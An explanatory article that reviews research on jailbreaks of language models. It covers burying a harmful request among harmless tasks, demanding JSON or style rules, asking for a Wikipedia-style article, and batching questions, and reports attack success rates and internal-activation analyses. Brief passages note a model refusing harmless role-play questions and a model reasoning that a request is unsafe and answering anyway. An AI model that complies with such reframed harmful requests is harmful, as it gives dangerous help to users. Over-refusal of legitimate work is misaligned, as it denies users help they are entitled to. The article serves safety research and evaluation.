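# Why extra tasks, unusual output formats and named web sources can weaken a language model's refusals

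## How models learn to refuse, and what their safety training leaves out

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on these models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A refusal is a response that declines the harmful part of a request, so a model that completes two harmless tasks but declines a dangerous one has still refused.

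A model's refusals depend on the form of a request as well as its content. A model that refuses a plainly worded request sometimes answers it when it appears in a list of other tasks, comes with an instruction to reply in a data format, or is phrased as a request for an article in the style of a known website. A rewording or reframing that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Knowing where a model's abilities and refusals come from helps explain why the form of a request matters.

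### From web text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Most companies don't publish these collections, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the ones used for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a collection of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04%, which is still 2.5 billion tokens.

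A model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue text. It has not yet learned to stop after answering a question, let alone to decline one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

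Next, in instruction training, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns the format of a conversation and to do what the user asks. Preference tuning then shifts the model toward responses that people or other models have judged better. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Safety training is later training on a much smaller set of examples, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It has no fixed place in the training order because developers mix its examples into the other stages. For the chat version of Olmo 3, safety prompts make up 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in the instruction stage (about 5%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 in the preference stage (about 10%). Pretraining used some 35,000 documents for every safety prompt in the instruction stage. This ratio is rough because prompts and documents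 differ and other stages also included safety examples, but pretraining documents would still far outnumber safety examples after any reasonable correction.

The safety examples are also less varied in form than the text in a large web crawl, even when they go beyond plain requests. Olmo's come from three collections, one of which, WildJailbreak, includes jailbreak attempts.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to treat each request as either safe, and answer it in full, or unsafe, and refuse it. The model had to decide from the request's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues call the result brittle and give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering calculation and refused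 the one with slightly more suspicious wording. With GPT-5, OpenAI based its training on the safety of the answer instead.

### Preference data and a worked example

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Developers rely on it because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The marked response only has to be better than the other, so both may be poor. Some pairs involve no human judgment. For example, a developer can automatically generate one response with a formatting rule in the prompt and one without it, then mark the first as better.

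In preference pairs for safety training, the preferred response is often a refusal and the rejected one complies with the request. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 preference pairs that includes such cases. The model's developers compared refusals written by people with refusals they got the model to write, and chose the model's.

The older way to use these pairs relies on a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge during training. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers fit the reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.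 They also penalize the language model for drifting far from where it started, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text somewhat like the text it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any given reward, there is a formula for the best language model under that penalty. They turned the formula around, so that the reward of a response could be worked out from the language model's own probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. What is left is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

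$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The prompt is x, the preferred response is y_w and the rejected response is y_l. D is the set of all pairs, and 𝔼 is an average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage. The fraction ρ(y) is the first probability divided by the second, so it is above 1 when training has made the response more likely. Logarithms are natural. β is a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model in training closer to the reference model.

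Suppose x is a harmful request. The reference model gives the preferred response, a particular refusal, a probability of 0.02 and the rejected response, a harmful answer, a probability of 0.04. (Real probabilities for whole responses are far smaller.) Let β be 0.5. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

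If training then raises the probability of the refusal to 0.08 and cuts that of the harmful answer to 0.01, the fractions become 4 and 1/4, and their logarithms 1.386 and −1.386. The difference is 2.773, and multiplying by β gives 1.386. Since σ(1.386) is 0.8, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.223. The pair also has less effect on the model from here on, because the update weights each pair by one minus its σ value, and this weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

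| | Probability of the refusal | Probability of the harmful answer | σ value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Refusal rises, harmful answer falls | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Both fall | 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The last row has the same loss as the one above it, although the refusal is now less likely than at the start, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may also be harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a case in which training Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward refusals cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Much of the drop came from pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations in the model, and filtering out those pairs largely prevented it.

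A more general limit is that the loss includes only probabilities conditioned on the prompts x in D. Training can lower the loss by making refusals likely after those prompts. Whether refusals also become likely after the same request in another form depends on how the model generalizes, which the loss does not measure.

### Outside the training distribution

The training distribution is the range of inputs that a training set covers and how common each kind is. An input is outside the distribution when the set contains little or nothing like it, so the same input can be outside for one set but not for another. For example, a file of program code is well within Olmo's pretraining data but could be far outside a set of safety prompts made up of ordinary questions. A model may still behave well on an input outside the distribution, but training gives much less assurance that it will.

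Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful English requests into dozens of other languages and counted harmful answers. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave none to the English originals, but it gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Olmo's instruction data has 99,987 prompts from a multilingual collection, listed separately from the safety prompts. Its ability to follow requests in other languages may therefore have spread further than its refusals did, though the experiment did not trace the failures back to the data. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation, so an unfamiliar form is evidently not enough by itself to make refusals fail.

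These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests in a test that received a harmful answer. Neuwinger and colleagues used another language model to judge which answers counted as harmful. Other studies use people, or software that looks for stock phrases.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates often cannot be compared across studies. Studies may differ in how they define success, the mix of requests they use, and the test conditions, such as the model's settings. A study that makes many attempts at each request and keeps the most successful one also measures something different from a study that tries once. They liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would not show which treatment works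 better. Comparisons within one study, with the same requests and the same judge, are much more reliable, although a poor judge can distort those too.

### Two explanations for failed refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails. In one, which they called competing objectives, following instructions or continuing text naturally conflicts with refusing and overrides it. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims usually agree. But training also penalizes a model for ignoring harmless instructions, and a harmless-looking rule about style may be hard to follow while refusing in the usual words. Pretraining adds to the pressure, because in ordinary text a passage that has begun to answer a question seldom breaks off to decline it.

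A translator could face a similar conflict if an employer gave standing orders to translate every line of a letter and to leave out telephone numbers. The translator can follow both orders until a line consists only of a telephone number. Which order the translator then follows depends on which one the employer has drilled harder.

Wei and colleagues think this conflict is built into the usual training methods, because those methods penalize the model for moving away from its pretrained version. In DPO, β controls the same kind of constraint. If they are right, a larger model or dataset will not remove the conflict.

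The other failure is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Suppose a trainee learns to run a refund desk by watching customers at the counter. Those without a receipt are politely refused, but nobody explains the rule. When a refund request arrives by post without a receipt, the trainee, who has read letters for years, understands it easily and pays. More practice with letters might well fix this, but the same mistake could then happen with telephone calls or any other new kind of request. Larger models widen the problem because safety training has to cover each new ability.

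The evidence for both explanations was indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested. They could check whether jailbreaks based on the explanations worked, but not what the safety examples had left out.

They listed three ways of asking as cases of mismatched generalization. A user may place a harmful request among many unrelated ones. A user may ask for the answer in an unusual output format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data as labeled values. Or a user may ask for text as it would appear on a particular website, one that appeared in pretraining but was never mentioned in safety training. Extra tasks and format rules are both distractors, meaning harmless instructions that accompany a harmful request.

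In all three ways of asking, the model can handle the form, but its training may have included few refusals written that way. Olmo's data makes it easy to believe that a model can handle these forms. Pretraining included 409 billion tokens of code as well as the encyclopedia text, and 136,833 of the instruction prompts came from a collection devoted to following precise rules about the answer, more than all the safety prompts together. Refusals in these forms are probably rare, because encyclopedia articles and data files do not normally contain apologies or refusals. But for most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows how many such refusals the safety data contains. In the 2023 tests, all three ways of asking drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on a set of requests that it almost always refused when they were put plainly.

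The grouping is also slightly oversimplified. A demand for JSON is an instruction that a refusal in ordinary sentences would break, so competing objectives may also contribute. Some software enforces the format through constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break it. The model may then have no way to write an ordinary refusal.

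## The 2023 experiment that tested all three

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested about 30 ways of putting harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The simpler ones included asking for extra tasks, JSON output or a Wikipedia article. They presented the work in a talk at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. These models were replaced long ago, so the experiment doesn't directly show how current products behave. The results are still useful because all three techniques were tested on the same models, with the same requests and the same judges.

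### How the test worked

The main test used 32 harmful requests. Sixteen came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues adapted the other 16 from conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful text from Anthropic's models. The subjects included fraud, theft, weapons, harassment and self-harm. The developers had judged such requests harmful and used examples like them to guide safety training. If a model refused a request in plain form but answered it in another, it was therefore unlikely that the developers had simply overlooked the subject.

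The researchers sent each request to each model unchanged, as a control, and then in each altered form. They set the models to always choose the most likely next token and collected one response per request and form. They also put one easy, harmless question into every form to check whether a model could handle that form.

Wei and colleagues read and labeled the responses themselves, 2,970 of them for this set. They sorted them into three groups:

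- **Refusal:** the model declined the harmful part of the request.
- **Harmful answer:** the model did not refuse, and its response was both harmful and on the topic of the original request.
- **Unclear:** anything else, such as a response from a model that had misunderstood. Their example is a recipe for a bath bomb in reply to a question about bombs.

A response that completed only the harmless tasks therefore counted as a refusal. A judge who counted any helpful content as compliance would have recorded failures where the safety training had worked.

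### What the models did

| Form of the request | GPT-4: harmful answers | 95% interval | Claude v1.3: harmful answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 0.03 (1 of 32) | 1% to 16% | 0.00 (0 of 32) | 0% to 11% |
| With extra harmless tasks | 0.44 (14 of 32) | 28% to 61% | 0.47 (15 of 32) | 31% to 64% |
| With a JSON style rule | 0.34 (11 of 32) | 20% to 52% | 0.09 (3 of 32) | 3% to 24% |
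| As a Wikipedia article | 0.38 (12 of 32) | 23% to 55% | 0.00 (0 of 32) | 0% to 11% |

Wei and colleagues published the rates, and the counts can be calculated from them. They gave no confidence intervals for this set. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

With so few requests, the method used to calculate the intervals matters. The usual textbook formula, based on the bell curve, adds a margin on each side of the observed rate. For Claude's 0 of 32, that margin is zero, which would imply that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such formulas usually make error bars much too small when a test set is small. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which allows for a true rate of up to 11% after 32 refusals.

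Even these intervals may be too narrow for harmful requests in general. The calculation assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose the 32 requests to cover different harms. Some requests were also similar to each other, such as the two that asked for offensive jokes and the two that concerned self-harm.

### What 32 requests can settle

GPT-4 gave 14 harmful answers with extra tasks, 12 with Wikipedia articles and 11 with JSON. The intervals overlap heavily, but overlap is a crude test because every form used the same requests. A better test is to count the requests that succeeded in one form and failed in another. The published totals don't include that count, but we can work out the extreme cases.

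The experiment cannot rank the three techniques on GPT-4. Extra tasks succeeded on 14 requests and JSON on 11. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if every request that succeeded with JSON also succeeded with extra tasks, leaving three requests that succeeded only with extra tasks. Even then, if the two techniques were equally effective, all three requests would favor the same one a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way.

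The experiment can show that each technique had an effect on GPT-4. GPT-4 answered one request when the requests were unchanged and 11 when JSON was used. In the case least favorable to JSON, that one request was not among the 11, so 12 requests had different outcomes, 11 of them answered only with JSON. Twelve coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about 0.6% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the other two techniques, with which GPT-4 answered more requests.

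Claude v1.3, by contrast, gave 15 harmful answers with extra tasks and only 3 with JSON, a gap unlikely to be due to chance under any arrangement. But the gap between JSON's 3 and the control's 0 could be due to chance, like GPT-4's gap of three requests, so the JSON rule may have had no effect on Claude's refusals.

Wei and colleagues also ran a larger test with 317 harmful requests, none of which they had seen before they collected the data. They tested only the three methods that had done best on the small set, which did not include extra tasks, JSON or Wikipedia on its own. The results for each of those techniques alone therefore come only from the original 32 requests.

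They also reported a 100% success rate for both GPT-4 and Claude, counting a request as a success if at least one of its 28 forms drew a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that counting the best of many attempts raises such rates. If each of 28 attempts had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The 100% figure is relevant to a person who keeps trying, but it is not comparable with the 44% for extra tasks.

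### What counted as a harmful answer

The ranking of the techniques on GPT-4 also depends on how unclear responses are counted. GPT-4 gave five unclear responses to the Wikipedia requests and two to each of the other types. In one, it turned a request for a disguised hateful message into an encyclopedia-style article about criticism of a religion. If every non-refusal counted as a success, Wikipedia articles would rank first with 17 of 32, followed by extra tasks with 16 and JSON with 13.

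The labels also did not reflect the quality of an answer. A vague answer counted as much as a precise one if it was harmful and on topic. Wei and colleagues had the impression that the answers were often informative and accurate, but they did not measure this.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a test that scores responses on a scale. It gives a refusal zero. It marks any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, rescales both marks to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. A response marked 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing would get rescaled marks of 0.25 and 0.5, and a score of 0.375. Under a yes-or-no label, the same response might count as a complete success.

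Souly and colleagues retested a range of published methods, including all three techniques, on later models. The scores were usually well below the rates the methods' inventors had reported. The scoring is only one possible reason, because the models and the requests had changed too. They also tested whether altering a request made the answer worse. They put altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had tried to remove its safety training, and altered harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. Refusals were not expected in either test, so any drop in quality had to come from the altered form. The forms that most often got past refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from these two. Some of the harmful answers counted in 2023 may therefore have been of little use.

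Human labeling did spare Wei and colleagues a larger error. Souly and colleagues found that software that searched for stock refusal phrases scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than human judges did, on a scale from 0 to 1. More sophisticated automated judges still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six and reports large differences in how well they match human labels, even among those that use the same underlying model. The judges that split the evaluation into smaller questions did better.

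Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. A judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The form of a response could have had a similar effect in the 2023 experiment if, for example, short JSON fragments were harder to judge than paragraphs. The judges had also devised many of the methods they were judging, although they followed a written labeling scheme.

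### Which failure explains which technique

Wei and colleagues attributed the success of all three techniques to mismatched generalization, meaning that the models could handle the forms but their safety training had not covered them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 all answered the harmless question correctly in all three forms, which shows that they could handle them. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether safety training had covered the forms.

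**JSON.** The paper classifies JSON inconsistently. Its JSON test uses a style rule, and it discusses style rules under competing objectives. The test also limited the length of each piece of text, which would get in the way of an ordinary refusal even without JSON. No test separated the two effects.

The test most comparable to the JSON one restricted vocabulary and punctuation but did not ask for a data format. GPT-4 gave 7 harmful answers under these restrictions and 11 with JSON, while Claude gave 8 and 3. So a style rule could weaken refusals without a data format, and JSON did not consistently lead to more harmful answers. This favors competing objectives as the explanation, though not decisively, because prose written under such restrictions is unusual too, and safety training may have contained few refusals that looked like it.

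For extra tasks, Wei and colleagues ran a variation in which they added a harmless task and then told the model to ignore it. The rate of harmful answers was 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.00 for Claude, down from 0.44 and 0.47. If the extra tasks had been drawing the models away from refusing, canceling the added task should lower the rate, as it did. If the prompt only looked unfamiliar, canceling should lower the rate less, because a prompt that sets a task and then withdraws it is also unusual.

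The canceled version also had fewer extra tasks and put the harmful request in a different place. Either change could have made the request easier to recognize as harmful. Claude's drop from 15 harmful answers to none is far too large to be due to chance, but the cancellation, the simpler prompt or both could have caused it. GPT-4's drop from 14 to 6 could be due to chance if the two versions succeeded on largely different requests.

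Another test put the harmful request among several poetry tasks, and each model gave only 4 harmful answers. Adding tasks was evidently not enough on its own to weaken refusals.

The same paper tested a different technique with a better-controlled comparison than it used for any of the three. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of rules that discouraged the usual wording of refusals, and it gave 8 harmful answers. When they reversed the rules to allow or encourage that wording, it gave none. The two prompts had almost the same length and layout, so the content of the rules probably caused the difference.

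**Wikipedia articles.** Asking for a Wikipedia article changes a prompt in at least two ways. It names a website, and it turns a question or an order into a request for an article about a topic. Wei and colleagues did not test asking for an article without naming a website, so they could not show that the name made any difference. Wikipedia was also the only site they tested. They illustrate the idea with a site known for fake news, where a harmful article would fit in much better with the rest of the content.

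GPT-3.5 Turbo's results do not fit a simple version of the mismatch explanation. The model could write Wikipedia-style articles, but it gave only one harmful answer to the Wikipedia requests, the same number as to the unchanged requests. It gave 9 with JSON and 8 with extra tasks. Perhaps its safety training covered article requests better than GPT-4's did, or perhaps its refusals carried over to them more easily. Wei and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that larger models can have new gaps in their safety training, but these two models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show that size was the reason here.

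### Claude's zero on Wikipedia articles

Claude v1.3 refused all 32 harmful Wikipedia requests. It answered the harmless question in the same form, so it was not rejecting everything in that form. Under two popular role-play prompts, by contrast, it refused even the harmless question. Wei and colleagues saw its refusals of role-play as a sign that Anthropic had trained against that technique in particular. But one harmless question is a small test of over-refusal, and Claude might still have refused legitimate requests for articles on sensitive subjects such as drugs or terrorism.

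The zero has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have included article requests in Claude's safety training. Claude may have learned to recognize a harmful subject whatever kind of text the user wants, and the request still stated the subject in plain words. Or Claude may have failed too rarely for 32 requests to reveal it. If it failed 5% of the time, it would still refuse all 32 about one time in five.

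The result rules out the idea that asking for a Wikipedia article defeated safety training in general. It doesn't show that Claude was safe with other websites, or that it was the safer model overall, since it gave a harmful answer to nearly half of the requests that came with extra tasks.

### What closed training data left open

To confirm mismatched generalization directly, a researcher would need to know how often the safety data contained each form, then change that amount and see whether refusals changed too. Wei and colleagues could do neither because the models were closed. They inferred that a form was missing from safety training partly from its success in getting past refusals. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because a technique's failure can be explained by saying the training covered it, and its success by saying the training did not. The researchers called for open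 copies of safety-trained models that others could study in detail.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied most of the 2023 techniques to 352 harmful requests on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Open models let researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each technique, the team calculated the average difference in activations between a request in altered form and the same request in plain form. They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it was answering.

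Subtracting the difference for one technique restored most refusals against the others too, even across the two categories that Wei and colleagues had proposed. It should have done little against the others if each technique worked through a separate mechanism. After the difference for extra tasks was subtracted, 0% to 14% of previously successful requests still succeeded, depending on the model. Subtracting the difference for JSON left 0% to 3% successful. Subtracting a random quantity of the same size left 57% to 71% successful, so disruption alone explains only part of the effect.

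Ball and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. Successful techniques usually weakened this signal by the end of the prompt, and extra tasks were among those that weakened it most. This suggests that extra tasks made the models represent the questions as less harmful, which fits mismatched generalization better than a conflict in which the model recognizes the harm but follows the user's instructions anyway. But the evidence is correlational, and techniques that weakened the signal more did not consistently succeed more often. When a technique worked despite only a small drop, the researchers could not tell whether the model had failed to connect the harm it recognized with refusing, or had made the connection but still followed the user's instructions.

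The two failures can also occur together, and counting harmful answers alone cannot show how much each contributes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not understood well enough.

Researchers could easily design the missing comparisons now, but would have difficulty running them on the original models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues did not specify which version they used. Later researchers have had to study the same techniques on other models.

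## Harmful requests placed among harmless ones

In the 2023 experiment, prompts with extra tasks differed from plain requests in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell what had weakened the refusals. A list of unrelated questions, one of them harmful, is a simpler case. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested it on six models in *Safety in Batches?*, an August 2026 study from KAIST, a South Korean research university. They also looked inside the models for a cause of the weakened refusals, then retrained two of the models to see whether the problem would go away.

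### Why people put several questions in one prompt

Developers usually pay for a model by the token, and many jobs repeat the same instructions for every item. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer reviews, with 500 tokens of instructions and about 50 tokens per review. Sending ten reviews separately takes about 5,500 input tokens, while sending them together takes about 1,000 because the instructions appear only once.

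Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed putting several questions in one prompt in *Batch Prompting*. With six questions per prompt, they cut costs by up to a factor of five, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply in very large batches, so the savings are limited.

"Batch" can also refer to prompts from many users that a company's servers process at the same time but keep separate, as they often do. Kadadekar, in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found in one test that such batching changed the safety label of a response in only 0.51% of cases. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied a different risk: when a service merges several users' questions into one prompt, one user's instruction can affect the answers the others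 get. In the KAIST study, a single user writes the whole prompt.

### What happened to refusals in a batch

Kim and colleagues tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-14B and Qwen-3-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude-4.6-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Flash). They took harmful questions from two public collections, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and put each question in a prompt with harmless ones, mostly school math problems.

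| Source of the harmful questions | Harmful answers when asked alone | Harmful answers in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (100 questions) | 0.8% | 62.2% |
| StrongREJECT (313 questions) | 0.4% | 66.6% |

These are averages over the six models, and the effect was large in all of them. The lowest rate for any model on JailbreakBench was 52% (95% confidence interval about 42% to 62%, with 100 questions), far above the 0% to 2% when the models got the same questions alone.

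Kim and colleagues compared the math accuracy of three of the models with and without batching, and the changes ranged from a loss of 6.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.6. The models' abilities therefore carried over to batches much better than their refusals did, as mismatched generalization predicts.

When the researchers padded the batches for Qwen-3-8B with irrelevant text, making them more than four times as long, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 82% to 79%, so length was not the reason for the high rate.

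The batch prompts also included instructions on how to answer, some of which discouraged refusing. To check whether these instructions could explain the result, Kim and colleagues sent them with a single harmful question. Four models gave harmful answers only 1% to 3% of the time, so the instructions alone were not enough. But Kim and colleagues report no tests of batches without the instructions. The batch may have caused nearly all of the failures, as they believe, or the failures may have required both the batch and the instructions. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in the 2023 results, harmful requests placed among poetry tasks drew few harmful answers.

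Three guard models, separate models that check text for harm, labeled each response by majority vote. This panel agreed with GPT-5.3-Chat on 94% of the responses used to check it, but GPT-5.3-Chat is itself a language model and was one of the six under test. Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison with human judges. Yes-or-no labels also fit mixed responses badly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that a response may open with a refusal and still contain useful harmful material. Kim and colleagues used StrongREJECT's questions but not its graded scoring, so the 66.6% is weak evidence of how useful the answers were. These labeling errors could move the averages by several points, but they could hardly produce a 60-point gap.

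### What reward models prefer

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations, one about training and one about the model's internal activity. The training explanation starts from the three main ways a model can respond to a mixed list, which are to refuse everything, refuse only the harmful item, or answer everything. Refusing only the harmful item is clearly best, since it is safe and still helps with the rest.

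The researchers wrote three responses to batches of different sizes: one answered everything, one refused everything, and one refused only the harmful request. Four publicly available reward models then scored them. As the number of harmless questions grew, the scores of both safe responses fell relative to answering everything. Past a certain batch size, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. Where refusing only the harmful request still scored higher than answering everything, the gap kept shrinking. Training a language model on such scores would therefore encourage refusal less as batches grew.

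Some of this shrinkage would occur even with a reward model that recognized harm perfectly. Refusing everything becomes a worse response as the list grows, because it leaves more harmless questions unanswered. The advantage of refusing only the harmful item can shrink too. Suppose a reward model scores each item separately and averages the scores, and that refusing a harmful question scores 4 points higher than answering it. If that is the only question, the safe response wins with probability σ(4), or 0.98, under the Bradley-Terry model. In a list of ten where the two responses differ only on that item, the gap between the averages is 0.4 points and the probability falls to σ(0.4), or 0.60. Real reward models do not average in this way, but they give one score to a whole response, and one item is a smaller part of a longer response.

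Kim and colleagues also considered the objection that the reward models had never seen batches and were scoring them erratically. They held the format fixed and varied the harmful content and its place in the list. The gap changed systematically, along with how often language models gave harmful answers, so the scores reflected the content to some degree.

The larger difficulty is linking these scores to the six models. Developers keep their own reward models private, so the four reward models tested were stand-ins. A reward model also affects a language model only through the prompts used in training, so if a developer never trained on batches, its reward model's scoring of them could not have caused the failure. The narrow gap would then point to a risk in future training on batches, and the failure would have another cause, such as how refusals learned from single questions generalize.

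### A signal that fades before the answer begins

The explanation about internal activity relies on a discovery from 2024. At each layer of a language model, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

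$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, r, is the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. So the direction helps cause refusals.

Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, the similarity fell as they added harmless questions, and it approached the level of an entirely harmless prompt.

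The signal could have weakened because the model did not detect the harmful question. To test this, the researchers trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, here whether a prompt is harmful. One probe read the activations at the end of the harmful question, and the other at the end of the whole prompt. On ordinary single prompts not used in training, they were right 99.5% and 100% of the time.

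On batches, the probe at the harmful question gave an estimated probability of harm of 0.907. The probe at the end of the prompt gave 0.846 in the smallest batches and only 0.171 in the largest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the harm where it occurs, but that less of this information reaches the point where the answer starts as batches grow.

Ball and colleagues left open whether models sometimes fail to connect the harm they recognize with refusing. The probe at the harmful question suggests that a model can still recognize harm without refusing. Other work also separates recognition from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a model's activations still marked a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal are quite different in the late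 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

A fading signal at the end of the prompt may be normal. A list of one harmful and nine harmless questions is mostly harmless, and activations that summarize the whole list should perhaps reflect that. The model can also still refuse after it starts writing, because it can draw on the harmful question again when it reaches that item. Kim and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the text contributes to the next token, and found that the model gave more weight to the harmful question in successful attacks than in failed ones. That rules out simple neglect of the question, though a model would be expected to draw heavily on any question it is answering. Explaining why the model doesn't refuse when it reaches the harmful question would require measurements taken while it writes.

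With its reasoning mode on, Qwen-3-8B still gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions, compared with 82% with it off. In reasoning that Kim and colleagues examined, the model identified the question as unsafe and considered refusing, then answered anyway. This too looks more like competing objectives than a failure to interpret the form of the question. But written reasoning does not reliably show what a model computes, and the instructions that discouraged refusing may have been the deciding factor.

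There are also two reasons to be cautious about the measurements. First, both probes learned from single prompts, so a batch is outside their training distribution, and the probe at the end of the prompt may be reacting partly to that. Second, the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate public collections, which differ in style as well as in harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared directions computed from such separate collections with directions from matched pairs, which shared a template and differed only in the harmful part. The directions from matched pairs had consistently stronger effects on refusal. A direction from unmatched data may therefore capture other differences besides harm, and a math problem could lower the score for reasons unrelated to safety.

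Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same overall effect.

Dilution also occurs without competing instructions. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes a test in which models had to pick out the harmful sentences in a text. As the number of harmless sentences grew and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed, a Llama 3 model missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. Finding the harmful sentences was the task itself, so a conflict with other instructions could not explain the decline.

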